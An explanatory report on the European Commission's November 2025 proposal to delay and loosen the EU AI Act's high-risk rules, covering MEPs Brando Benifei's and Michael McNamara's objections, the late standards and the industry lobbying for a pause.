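# Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara and the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules

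## The two MEPs, the high-risk rules and what the Commission proposed

Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara are members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who have co-chaired its working group on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The heaviest, for "high-risk" systems, were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay those dates by up to 16 months and loosen several other parts of the Act. Both MEPs criticised the proposal. McNamara then helped to negotiate the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), dated 8 July 2026.

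### Who the two MEPs are

Benifei, an Italian in the Socialists and Democrats group, negotiated the original Act. A rapporteur is the MEP who drafts the position on a bill and negotiates it for a committee. When two committees share a bill, each appoints one, and the two are called co-rapporteurs. The European Parliament's March 2024 press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* names Benifei as co-rapporteur for the internal market committee (IMCO) and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the centrist group Renew Europe, as co-rapporteur for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). Parliament approved the text that month by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

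McNamara had no part in that negotiation because he became an MEP only in July 2024, after the Act's text was settled. He is an Irish barrister and a former member of the Irish parliament, and he sits with Renew Europe as an independent (De Melo Ponce, 2024, *The Renew Europe Group welcomes independent MEP Michael McNamara*).

In October 2024, Parliament chose McNamara and Benifei to co-chair a group monitoring how the Commission and the member states put the Act into practice. McNamara would represent LIBE and Benifei IMCO, according to Kroet (2024), in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*. In January 2026, McNamara became LIBE's rapporteur on the Commission's proposal to amend the Act, and IMCO's post went to Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, as Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task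 of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported. Unlike Benifei, McNamara had not negotiated the original Act.

### What makes a system high-risk

The Act sorts AI by the harm it could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

One route applies to an AI system that is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one. The system is high-risk if that law also requires an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale. The Act lists these product laws in Annex I, so the systems are called "Annex I systems". The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, counts 20 such laws in *High-risk AI systems*, including those on toys, machinery, radio equipment and medical devices. The Act works indirectly in some sectors. In civil aviation, for example,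 the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the aviation law.

The other way in depends on use. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services such as healthcare and banking
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

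A program that ranks job applicants is an Annex III system whether or not it comes inside any regulated product.

But a system in one of Annex III's eight areas does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares material for an assessment that someone else will make. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The provider, meaning the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market, decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Under the original Act, it then had to write down its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database.

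Most of the obligations for high-risk systems fall on the provider. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, a law firm's summary, the provider must continuously identify and reduce risks, train and test the system on relevant and representative data, and draw up technical documentation. It must also make the system log its own operation, keep the logs for at least six months, and ensure that a human can oversee the system. The Act's *Article 16*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, also requires the provider to declare that the system conforms to the law, apply the CE mark familiar from electrical goods, register the system and correct faults. Before these steps, the system must pass a conformity assessment. Of the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside body for this.

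### The original dates and the role of standards

According to the European Commission's original *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027.

Companies were also waiting for harmonised standards. The Act requires a provider to manage risk and use representative data, but it does not specify which tests or procedures are good enough. The standards are meant to fill that gap. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, lead the drafting at the Commission's request, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. According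 to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the authority, which has to show that the system does not comply.

Providers don't have to use the standards and may demonstrate compliance in another way, at their own expense and risk. But some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has followed harmonised standards, and the AI Act allows this for a high-risk system only if standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all of the AI requirements. Without either, the manufacturer loses that option. By November 2025 the standards were late, and several governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

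### How the delay would have worked

In COM(2025) 836, the European Commission proposed a movable start date for the high-risk rules, with a fixed limit, rather than simply writing later dates into the Act. The rules would apply six months after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available for Annex III systems, and twelve months after such a decision for Annex I systems. If no decision came, or if it came too late for these periods to end before the limit, the rules would apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

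If the declaration came on 1 March 2027, the Annex III rules would apply from 1 September 2027, about 13 months after the original date. Without a declaration, they would apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The longest possible delay for the Annex I rules was 12 months.

| Date of the Commission's declaration | Annex III rules apply | Annex I rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
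| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| No declaration | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| *Original Act, for comparison* | *2 August 2026* | *2 August 2027* |

In the middle case, six months from 1 July 2027 would run into January 2028, so the December date applies to Annex III instead. The twelve-month countdown for Annex I still ends before its own limit. The last day a declaration could affect Annex III was therefore 2 June 2027.

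Member states had questions about the proposal, including why the Commission did not just move the dates. The Commission answered in a December 2025 presentation, which circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It replied that the first timetable had misjudged how long the preparations would take, and that a link to the support tools would give companies legal certainty, with the end dates as a safeguard. It was less definite about what would count as "adequate". The proposal's preamble lists harmonised standards, common specifications (the Commission's own substitute for standards) and Commission guidelines among the measures it "may include", but sets no minimum. This seems to leave room for a declaration that rests largely on guidelines, and the Commission did say it was preparing guidelines to bridge the gap where standards were most delayed.

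The Commission would also have made the decision alone. Parliament or the Council can object to a delegated act, a type of Commission measure, and stop it. The Commission argued that this procedure did not fit, since its decision would only confirm a fact and not amend or supplement the Act.

The delay covers Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. Until that article applies, no system is legally high-risk, so rules elsewhere in the Act that depend on the label don't cover any systems. The Commission gave the example of Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. It could formally start to apply on time but would have no practical effect.

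A later start also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. The Act exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the rules began to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 would have fallen under the rules on the original timetable, but under the proposal, with no declaration, it would have stayed exempt unless its design changed significantly. According to the preamble, a single unit lawfully on the market before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of age.

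### The other changes

The delay drew most of the attention, but the proposal would have eased or rearranged a good deal else in the Act.

- Since February 2025 every provider of an AI system, and every organisation that uses one (a "deployer"), had been under a duty to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. The proposal would replace this duty of "AI literacy" with one on the Commission and the member states to encourage such training. The Commission expected businesses to save €222.75 million from this change, about half of the maximum yearly saving from all the AI amendments, according to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service.
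- A provider that judged its Annex III system exempt from high-risk status would no longer have to register it in the EU database. It would still have to document its reasons and show them to an authority on request, and authorities could still overrule the exemption and fine a provider that had used it to get round the rules.
- The Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where they needed it to detect and correct bias. The proposal would extend this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, with safeguards such as limits on access and deletion afterwards. It would also lower the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".
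- Small and medium-sized firms already enjoyed simpler documentation and lower ceilings on fines. "Small mid-caps" would now share these, a class that Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in annual turnover.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way from 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that day would get until 2 February 2027. Newer ones would get no extra time.
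- The AI Office, the Commission's own department for AI, would become the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model underneath, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. AI in products under Annex I would stay with the sectoral authorities. The Commission put the staff it would need at 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving people.

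It is odd to call the last item an easing. It moves power from national authorities to Brussels, and a company that deals with one supervisor instead of possibly several may save money but face just as much scrutiny. The remaining provisions are more technical. For example, they would widen the scope for testing high-risk systems in real conditions and drop a compulsory template for the plans providers use to monitor their systems after sale.

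### How a proposal becomes law

The Commission can propose a change to the AI Act but cannot enact one. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must adopt the same text. Each first decides its own position. In Parliament, IMCO and LIBE shared the file, so McNamara and Kokalari drafted amendments and negotiated them with "shadow" rapporteurs, the MEPs who follow a bill for the other political groups. The two committees then voted, and the full Parliament approved a mandate to negotiate. Parliament, the Council and the Commission next meet in a trilogue to agree on a common text. Parliament and the Council must both formally approve the result before it is published in the Official Journal and takes effect.

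All of these steps had to fit into the eight and a half months between the proposal's publication on 19 November 2025 and 2 August 2026, the original date for Annex III systems. Without an amending law in force by then, the high-risk rules would have applied as first written, whether or not the standards existed.

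## The case for stopping the clock and the lobbying behind it

People who wanted a delay feared that the high-risk rules would take effect before companies had the means to follow them. Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, argued in October 2025 that companies lacked the necessary standards and guidelines, and that rules they could not follow were pointless. "It's our fault if we're not ready", she said, according to Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Supporters of the Act could also hold this view. The EU had promised companies a recognised way to prove compliance and had not delivered it. Without it, a firm would have to devise its own tests and hope that an authority accepted them.

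Companies could still comply without the standards, which are voluntary. The difficulty was more serious for products that need an outside check. Hanane Taidi, the head of TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, told Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that a country without its national structures in place cannot formally approve the bodies that carry out these checks. A manufacturer that needs a certificate would then have nowhere to get one, however good its system. But most Annex III providers assess themselves, so this argument is weak support for delaying the rules on hiring or credit software. It is stronger for regulated products, which already had until August 2027.

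Companies also complained of duplication. The European AI Forum, in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), objected to "duplicate documentation and assessments" on behalf of start-ups and small firms. For example, a maker of medical devices already has to pass an assessment under medical device law, and the AI Act adds requirements to it. Some product laws do not require a quality management system, but the Act does, and assessors would have to check it. A delay would not itself remove these overlaps, but it would give legislators time to do so.

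The last argument was that investment would go elsewhere. The Commission had projected that AI would add €3.4 trillion to the EU economy by 2030, and CCIA Europe warned in *AI Act* (2025) that a rushed start would put this at risk. CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Storyboard18's *EU tech lobby urges leaders to press pause on AI Act* reports that CCIA Europe cited a survey by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which two-thirds of European firms were unsure of their obligations. The survey is evidence that firms were confused, but it doesn't show that investment was lost, and Amazon has a stake in the outcome.

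Hugo Weber of the e-commerce software company Mirakl was more specific in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). He was comfortable with "90% of the AI Act", but he said that no one could define a substantial modification. A company that makes one to someone else's AI system takes on the duties of a provider. Weber also feared that American developers would withdraw their models from Europe, leaving European firms with worse tools than their competitors.

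### Why the standards and the authorities were late

In its December 2025 presentation to governments, the Commission blamed the original timetable but did not explain why the standards were late. The timing of its requests may be part of the reason. The Commission first requested standards for the high-risk rules in 2023, before Parliament had approved the Act's final text, so the drafters started work on a law that was still changing. It made another request in 2025, at most 19 months before the August 2026 date.

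Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Zenner still wanted regulators to press on, because he thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at the first sign of opposition.

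Governments had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Taidi says "many" missed the deadline but gives no number. Stieffatre reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil liberties group, brought regulators, member states and NGOs together in September 2025 and afterwards described a "vicious circle", in which the prospect of a delay leads governments to put off appointing their authorities. If that is right, the debate about a pause caused some of the unreadiness that governments cited in favour of one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, had said in June that uncertainty about the timetable had also made companies less willing to engage with the process.

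### The campaign, June to November 2025

The EU had recently "stopped the clock" on another set of rules, postponing companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their supply chains. The Polish government, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, floated doing the same for the AI Act, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. When ministers discussed it in early June, the Czech deputy minister Jan Kavalírek went further and suggested postponing everything not yet in place by two years. Spain's minister, Oscar López, supported simpler rules but not deregulation: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

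Virkkunen told the ministers that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Helzer and Torres (2025) went further, strongly supporting a delay and calling the Act unfit for implementation.

CCIA Europe made its own appeal on 26 June, the day EU leaders met in Brussels. It was most concerned about the rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, which were due to apply on 2 August 2025. A code of practice meant to help developers comply was overdue. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also backed a pause.

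The best-known appeal came on 3 July from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies that the investment firm General Catalyst had brought together. Its members asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop", as Kroet reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. They wanted it to cover both the general-purpose rules due that August and the high-risk rules due a year later. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" but did not attack the Act's principles. They hoped for changes to the rules as well as more time, and said that a pause would allow for "further simplification".

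The signatories included Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and Siemens Energy. None of the large American technology companies signed. Reports disagree about the total:

- The Financial Times counted 44 chief executives, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025).
- heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gives 46 companies, forums and associations.
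- Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, counted 49 business leaders.

RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 names, 46 of them companies and four associations or initiatives, including the EU AI Champions. Most of the disagreement over the number probably comes from whether reporters counted those four. The figure of 44 may come from an earlier version of the list.

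The Commission rejected the request the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock" and ruled out a grace period, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But Virkkunen had indicated that she would decide on a postponement by the end of August, and another spokesperson said of the planned simplification package that "all options remain open". Zenner had already described the Commission as "heavily divided".

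On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts, including Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi, published EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They argued that "simplification" was turning into deregulation without credible evidence that it was needed, and asked for a full impact assessment before any change. They also called it regrettable that industry was using the late standards as an argument when it was "mainly responsible" for the delay. Companies do play a large part in writing technical standards, and the signatories cited research on their influence there, but they offered no evidence that industry had mainly caused the delay.

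The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. In mid-September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, said the Commission should consider a pause because of unknown risks, whereas the companies were asking for clearer rules and more time. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reports that on 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told Parliament's civil liberties committee that there would be no "overall moratorium". Regnier had ruled out any pause in July, but Volman's wording left room for a partial one.

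By October the Czech Republic, Finland, Lithuania, Portugal and Denmark, which by then held the Council presidency, supported pausing parts of the Act. At the September round table, some governments had wanted any pause to be "limited and targeted".

On 7 November the Financial Times reported on a draft of the Commission's package. According to *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025), the draft would have given companies already using high-risk AI a one-year grace period and delayed fines for breaking transparency rules until August 2027. An unnamed senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about possible changes to the Act. Regnier now said that "a reflection is still ongoing" about delaying targeted parts of it. Three days later Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft contained no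 "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act. The two reports are compatible if the draft kept the start dates and only delayed enforcement. In that case, the Commission would have decided to postpone the rules for all high-risk systems only shortly before it published its proposal on 19 November.

### Did lobbying produce the proposal?

The July letter's signatories wanted more than the Commission proposed. They asked for a two-year pause that also covered general-purpose models. The Commission proposed a delay of at most 16 months for high-risk systems only, and left the rules on general-purpose models in force.

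Other industry requests were closer to what the Commission proposed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, compare the Commission's text with papers by companies and their associations in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). They quote CCIA and DigitalEurope, another trade association whose members include large technology firms, asking for start dates that depended on when standards or guidance became available. The Commission's proposal took the same approach.

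| | Rules covered | New start date | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Two years later | Yes |
| CCIA | The AI Act | At least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards | No |
| DigitalEurope | High-risk systems | At least 12 months after harmonised standards | No |
| Commission's proposal | High-risk systems | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that support is available | Yes: December 2027 or August 2028 |

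If the standards had appeared only in December 2027, DigitalEurope's formula would have delayed the high-risk rules until at least December 2028. Under the proposal's fixed limit, the Annex III rules would have applied in December 2027 regardless.

Some of the smaller changes match industry's requests more closely than the delay does. Dot Europe, a lobby group for internet companies, had asked that providers who judge their systems exempt from high-risk status should not have to register them. Google had asked for permission to use sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models, not just high-risk systems. The Commission proposed both changes.

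The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes it analyzed, some of them to data protection law, align closely with the positions of large technology companies. But the analysis includes only changes the Commission proposed, so it does not measure how many requests the Commission refused. The Commission did refuse some, and on the day of the proposal CCIA complained that it had not raised the computing threshold above which a model counts as a "systemic risk" or fixed the wording on copyright outside the EU.

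CCIA and DigitalEurope made their requests in a public consultation that the Commission ran in September and October. The Good Lobby's complaint that the Commission skipped public consultations is therefore overstated, although Francine Cunningham, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, also said that the process bypassed the usual consultations and impact assessments.

Several governments had publicly asked for a pause, and they would vote on the final law, so the Commission had reason to listen to them even if no company had written to it. But companies lobby governments too. Meta had been pressing the Irish government to argue in Brussels for weaker technology and data protection rules, according to The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (2026). After a year-long fight with the Commission over access, the newspaper also obtained letters that Meta, Google and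 Amazon had sent to Virkkunen. In one from December 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that Europeans had got AI technology later than others because of "regulatory delays". The passages the newspaper quotes contain no request for a pause.

The scale of the lobbying is better documented than its effect. In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists Meta as the largest spender, at €10 million. The figures come from the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations declare their spending in bands. According to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a translated German news report, the researchers used the lowest value of each band, except for the bottom one,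 where they used the midpoint of €5,000. The true total is therefore probably higher.

That figure covers all EU lobbying by 733 digital industry groups, including on competition and online content rules, not just AI, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026) gives a later figure of €73 million for the technology sector, but it includes only organisations that spend more than €1 million a year, so the lower figure does not mean that spending halved.

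Between January and June 2025, technology companies reported 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs, or about three per working day, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) identifies AI as the most common subject. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible for simplification, held 182 of the 184 meetings counted for 2025 with business, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). That count covers simplification in every field, including environmental law. It is good evidence of whom Dombrovskis heard from, but it doesn't show what persuaded the Commission.

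DigitalEurope's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, responded to the October study by saying that her association had grown because European manufacturers, hospitals and banks were going digital, and that their chief executives were deeply worried about complex rules. The Commission had not replied when The Brussels Times published *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. In November, Virkkunen denied that Brussels was responding to American pressure and said she wanted to support start-ups and smaller firms, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission accused of massive rollback of digital protections*. A Commission official told reporters that "simplification is not deregulation", according to the Cyprus Mail.

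There is some evidence of American influence, but it is slight. President Trump had threatened in August to put tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies, and the official quoted in the Financial Times confirmed that talks were taking place. Nothing in that account shows that Washington asked for this delay or that the Commission granted it in return for something. The model developers CCIA represents had pushed hardest for relief from the general-purpose AI rules, but they did not get a pause on those rules.

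The Commission's explanation for the delay, that the standards were late, is plausible. They were late, and Virkkunen had named this as a possible reason for postponement in June, a month before the companies' letter. But the Commission could have let the rules apply and relied on guidelines in the meantime, and lobbying may well have influenced its choice. Late standards do not explain the other changes, such as dropping the duty to register exempt systems in a public database, which providers can do without any standard. The Commission argued that dropping this duty would save companies money and spare them penalties for failing to register.

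## What Benifei and McNamara objected to

Benifei opposed any delay to the AI Act, at least in a letter he signed in November 2025. McNamara found a short delay acceptable and objected mainly to how the Commission was changing the law. Both complained that the Commission had not properly assessed the effects of its changes and that "simplification" could be a cover for weakening people's protections.

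### Benifei: no delay

Benifei was watching for a retreat well before the Commission proposed one. In October 2024, on the day the working group first met the AI Office, he said Parliament would press the Commission not to scale down its ambitions for the Act, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days*.

Benifei, who chairs Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, spoke about American pressure in March 2025, during a dispute over the code of practice for general-purpose models. The third draft of the code let developers choose whether to assess certain risks, including discrimination and threats to democratic processes. Benifei and other lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen that developers of the most powerful models had to assess them. The next day he told Fortune that it would be "very naive" to think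 such changes would make the Trump administration happy, "because it would never be enough".

He said this eight months before the omnibus, but the argument applies to any concession. One reaction to the Commission's proposal fits his prediction. CCIA Europe called for a "more ambitious, all-encompassing review", according to Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. But CCIA Europe is a trade association, and its response doesn't show what would have satisfied Washington.

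In July 2025, Benifei and McNamara jointly welcomed the finished code of practice, calling it a compromise and a "necessary first layer of protection", but they worried about how it would work in practice (Agence Europe, *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome "first level of protection"*). They do not appear to have issued a joint statement on the omnibus.

Benifei made his clearest objection on 11 November 2025, eight days before the Commission published its proposal. After a draft leaked, he and five other Socialists and Democrats wrote to Virkkunen in the S&D Group's *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), which he signed as "AI Act Rapporteur". They wrote that the group "firmly opposes any delay" because it would create legal uncertainty and expose people to the harms the Act addresses. They wanted the standards and the AI Office's guidance finished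 quickly instead.

The signatories also called removing Article 27 a "red line". That article requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. They also opposed any change to the list of sensitive areas in Annex III. The Commission's proposal changed neither Article 27 nor the list. But Article 27 covers only high-risk systems, so delaying the high-risk rules would also delay its effect.

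Stieffatre wrote in *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms* that the group rejected any reopening, modification or simplification of the Act before it came into force. The letter's signatories were slightly more flexible and were willing to consider streamlining EU digital law where this removed unnecessary overlap or an unjustified burden.

It was a group letter, so it is impossible to know which sentences were Benifei's. But he signed it as the Act's negotiator, so it is fair to take its position on the Act as his own. His next reported statement was more neutral. On 3 December he updated the internal market committee on the working group's meetings, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 8 December 2025* (2025). The AI Office had told the working group that standards were missing, that the Act overlapped with other laws and that national authorities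 were short of resources. It had also described the omnibus as targeted changes that left the Act's core alone. Benifei was passing on the AI Office's view and did not necessarily share it.

Five days later, he and McNamara were due to open a meeting about the Act with members of national parliaments. According to the programme in the Senato della Repubblica's *Democrazia, innovazione e legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the meeting was to be held behind closed doors under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

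### McNamara: a short delay, with evidence

McNamara discussed a possible pause in June 2025, at a retreat run by the IAPP and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The code of practice was overdue, and he said that companies needed time and needed to know what to comply with. He said "I think a delay is acceptable", but that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work" (Duball 2025, *Potential EU AI Act pause opens new questions*). He also called the Act "very far from perfect", though a welcome attempt to govern AI. His main example was the rules for general-purpose models, and he did not say how long a delay would be too long.

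McNamara made no widely reported statement on the omnibus in November or December 2025. When Parliament made him rapporteur in January 2026, he issued a statement, which the Irish news site Gript published in full. He did not object to the delay itself, and he accepted that speed mattered because the high-risk rules were due to apply in August. But he said that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability" and that amendments should simplify implementation without weakening the Act's core safeguards.

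He was blunter soon afterwards, when the civil liberties committee first discussed the Commission's digital package. Ermert reports in *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI* that he found it astonishing that the drafts reproduced proposals from the largest technology companies article by article. His wording is close to the title of Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's comparison of the Commission's text with industry papers, which he may have had in mind.

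McNamara explained his objections at greater length in two articles. In *Legislating in the age of AI*, written for the Irish magazine eolas in spring 2026, he admitted to an "instinctive unease" with omnibus laws, which change several rules at once. He agreed that bureaucracy needed reducing, but wrote that "simplification" was often an attempt to erode protections, based on "industry lobbying" rather than impact assessments. He thought it striking that the Commission wanted to amend the Act before its most important rules applied. He did not explain why the standards were late, calling that "a separate story in itself".

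On 2 July 2026, after Parliament and the Council had reached a deal, he wrote *Ireland's digital moment* (2026) for The Parliament, a Brussels magazine. He was more sympathetic to the delay here, calling the missing standards a "stark, practical crisis" and saying industry "could not reasonably comply" without them. But he repeated that omnibus laws could "quietly erode hard-won protections". Ireland had just taken over the Council presidency, and he urged it to serve citizens rather than "whichever Big Tech executive happened to visit Dublin most recently".

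McNamara had already called a delay acceptable in June 2025, seven months before he became rapporteur, though having a compromise to defend may later have made him more favourable to the delay.

### Where they differed

The two MEPs differed most on what should happen if the standards were not ready by August 2026. McNamara wanted to give companies more time. Benifei and his co-signatories wanted the standards finished quickly, but did not say what companies should do if the drafters failed. The standards were already late, and by 3 December Benifei himself was passing on the AI Office's warning about them.

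McNamara overstated the problem when he wrote that companies could not reasonably comply. Without the voluntary standards, most companies would have faced higher costs and more legal risk. That is a reason for a short delay, but it doesn't make compliance impossible. Benifei's position was harder to defend for regulated products that need an outside check.

### How far other MEPs agreed

The day after the Socialists and Democrats' letter became public, five members of Renew Europe, McNamara's group, wrote to the Commission. They asked it to withdraw anything contrary to fundamental rights and privacy, and not to lower its ambitions for controlling the riskiest AI systems. In *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan*, Stieffatre names three of the five, including the group's chair, Valérie Hayer. McNamara is not among the three.

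The Greens/EFA group also wrote to complain that the Commission was going well beyond technical simplification and was reducing the duties on risky AI systems. Leïla Chaibi of The Left planned a written question, with about thirty co-signatories from three groups, on how American technology lobbies had influenced the package.

These letters show broad unease, but not all of it was about the AI Act. Inside Privacy's *European Commission's Proposal to Revise the EU's AI Rules* explains that the Commission was preparing two bills, one on AI and another on data protection, cybersecurity and data sharing. The planned changes to data protection law alarmed Renew the most and took up far more of the Socialists and Democrats' letter than the AI Act did.

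The Commission seems to have listened on some points. Irena Joveva (2025), a Slovenian vice-chair of Renew who had signed the group's letter, told Parliament in late November that she was glad the Commission had taken the letter into account. She still accused the Commission of combining incompatible things under the guise of simplification.

Agence Europe reported that, after the Commission published the package, the Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and The Left planned to reject it. The European People's Party welcomed it. Renew was divided. It had "major concerns" about the package as a whole but approved of some of the measures to help businesses. McNamara's position was similar.

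### No impact assessment

Benifei and his co-signatories accused the Commission of breaking its "Better Regulation" commitment by reopening the Act "without fact-based assessment". McNamara made the same complaint in both of his articles. The Better Regulation rules call for an impact assessment before the Commission proposes anything likely to have significant effects. In that assessment, the Commission compares several options, estimates their costs and benefits, and identifies whom they would affect.

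The Commission told the internal market committee on 3 December that its reforms rested on "EU assessments", in the words of the Advertising Information Group's newsletter. It had consulted the public and estimated how much businesses would save. A full assessment could have taken months, and Parliament and the Council needed to finish before August 2026.

But an impact assessment should cover more than savings for businesses. The Commission should also have estimated how many hiring or credit systems would reach the market during the delay and stay exempt afterwards, and how this would affect the people those systems assess. The Socialists and Democrats offered no such estimate either, but the Commission was responsible for providing one because it proposed changing the law.

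Lack of time is also a better excuse for some changes than for others. The new dates were urgent, but the Commission could have put them in a separate short bill and taken longer to study the other changes, such as those to AI literacy and sensitive data. It had been considering a postponement since at least June.

### Simplification that weakens protections

The Commission denied that it was deregulating, and its denial has some merit. The proposal kept the Act's bans and most of the requirements for high-risk systems once the rules apply. Some critics thought the reform too timid. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and dismisses the changes in the final law as "more cosmetic than real".

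Delaying the high-risk rules by 16 months would mean they protect fewer people, even if the rules themselves stay the same. Job applicants would go without those protections during the delay, and systems launched in that time may stay exempt permanently.

The change on sensitive data is harder to judge, because it could protect people from discrimination while weakening their privacy. The Socialists and Democrats were concerned about letting more companies process such data to correct bias. Marina Kaljurand, one of their MEPs, asked the civil liberties committee whether processing personal data in AI models was automatically safer than processing it elsewhere. She had a point, since a company that holds data on people's health or ethnic origin can leak or misuse it. However, it is hard to tell whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants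 belong to it. In his eolas article, McNamara listed bias detection among the measures that Parliament had kept and strengthened.

McNamara complained that the Commission copied its wording from companies. If it did, it may have heard too little from anyone else, which is a good reason to examine each change closely. But a change that a company asks for can also be good policy.

### Changing a law before it applies

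Benifei's group and McNamara both criticised the Commission for revising the high-risk rules before they had ever applied, when nobody knew how well they would work or what they would actually cost. The best reply is that anyone could see the standards were missing without trying out the rules. This justifies a delay, but it doesn't support changing what the rules require.

The duty of AI literacy, however, had applied since February 2025, so the Commission had nine months of experience to draw on. This makes the lack of an assessment harder to excuse.

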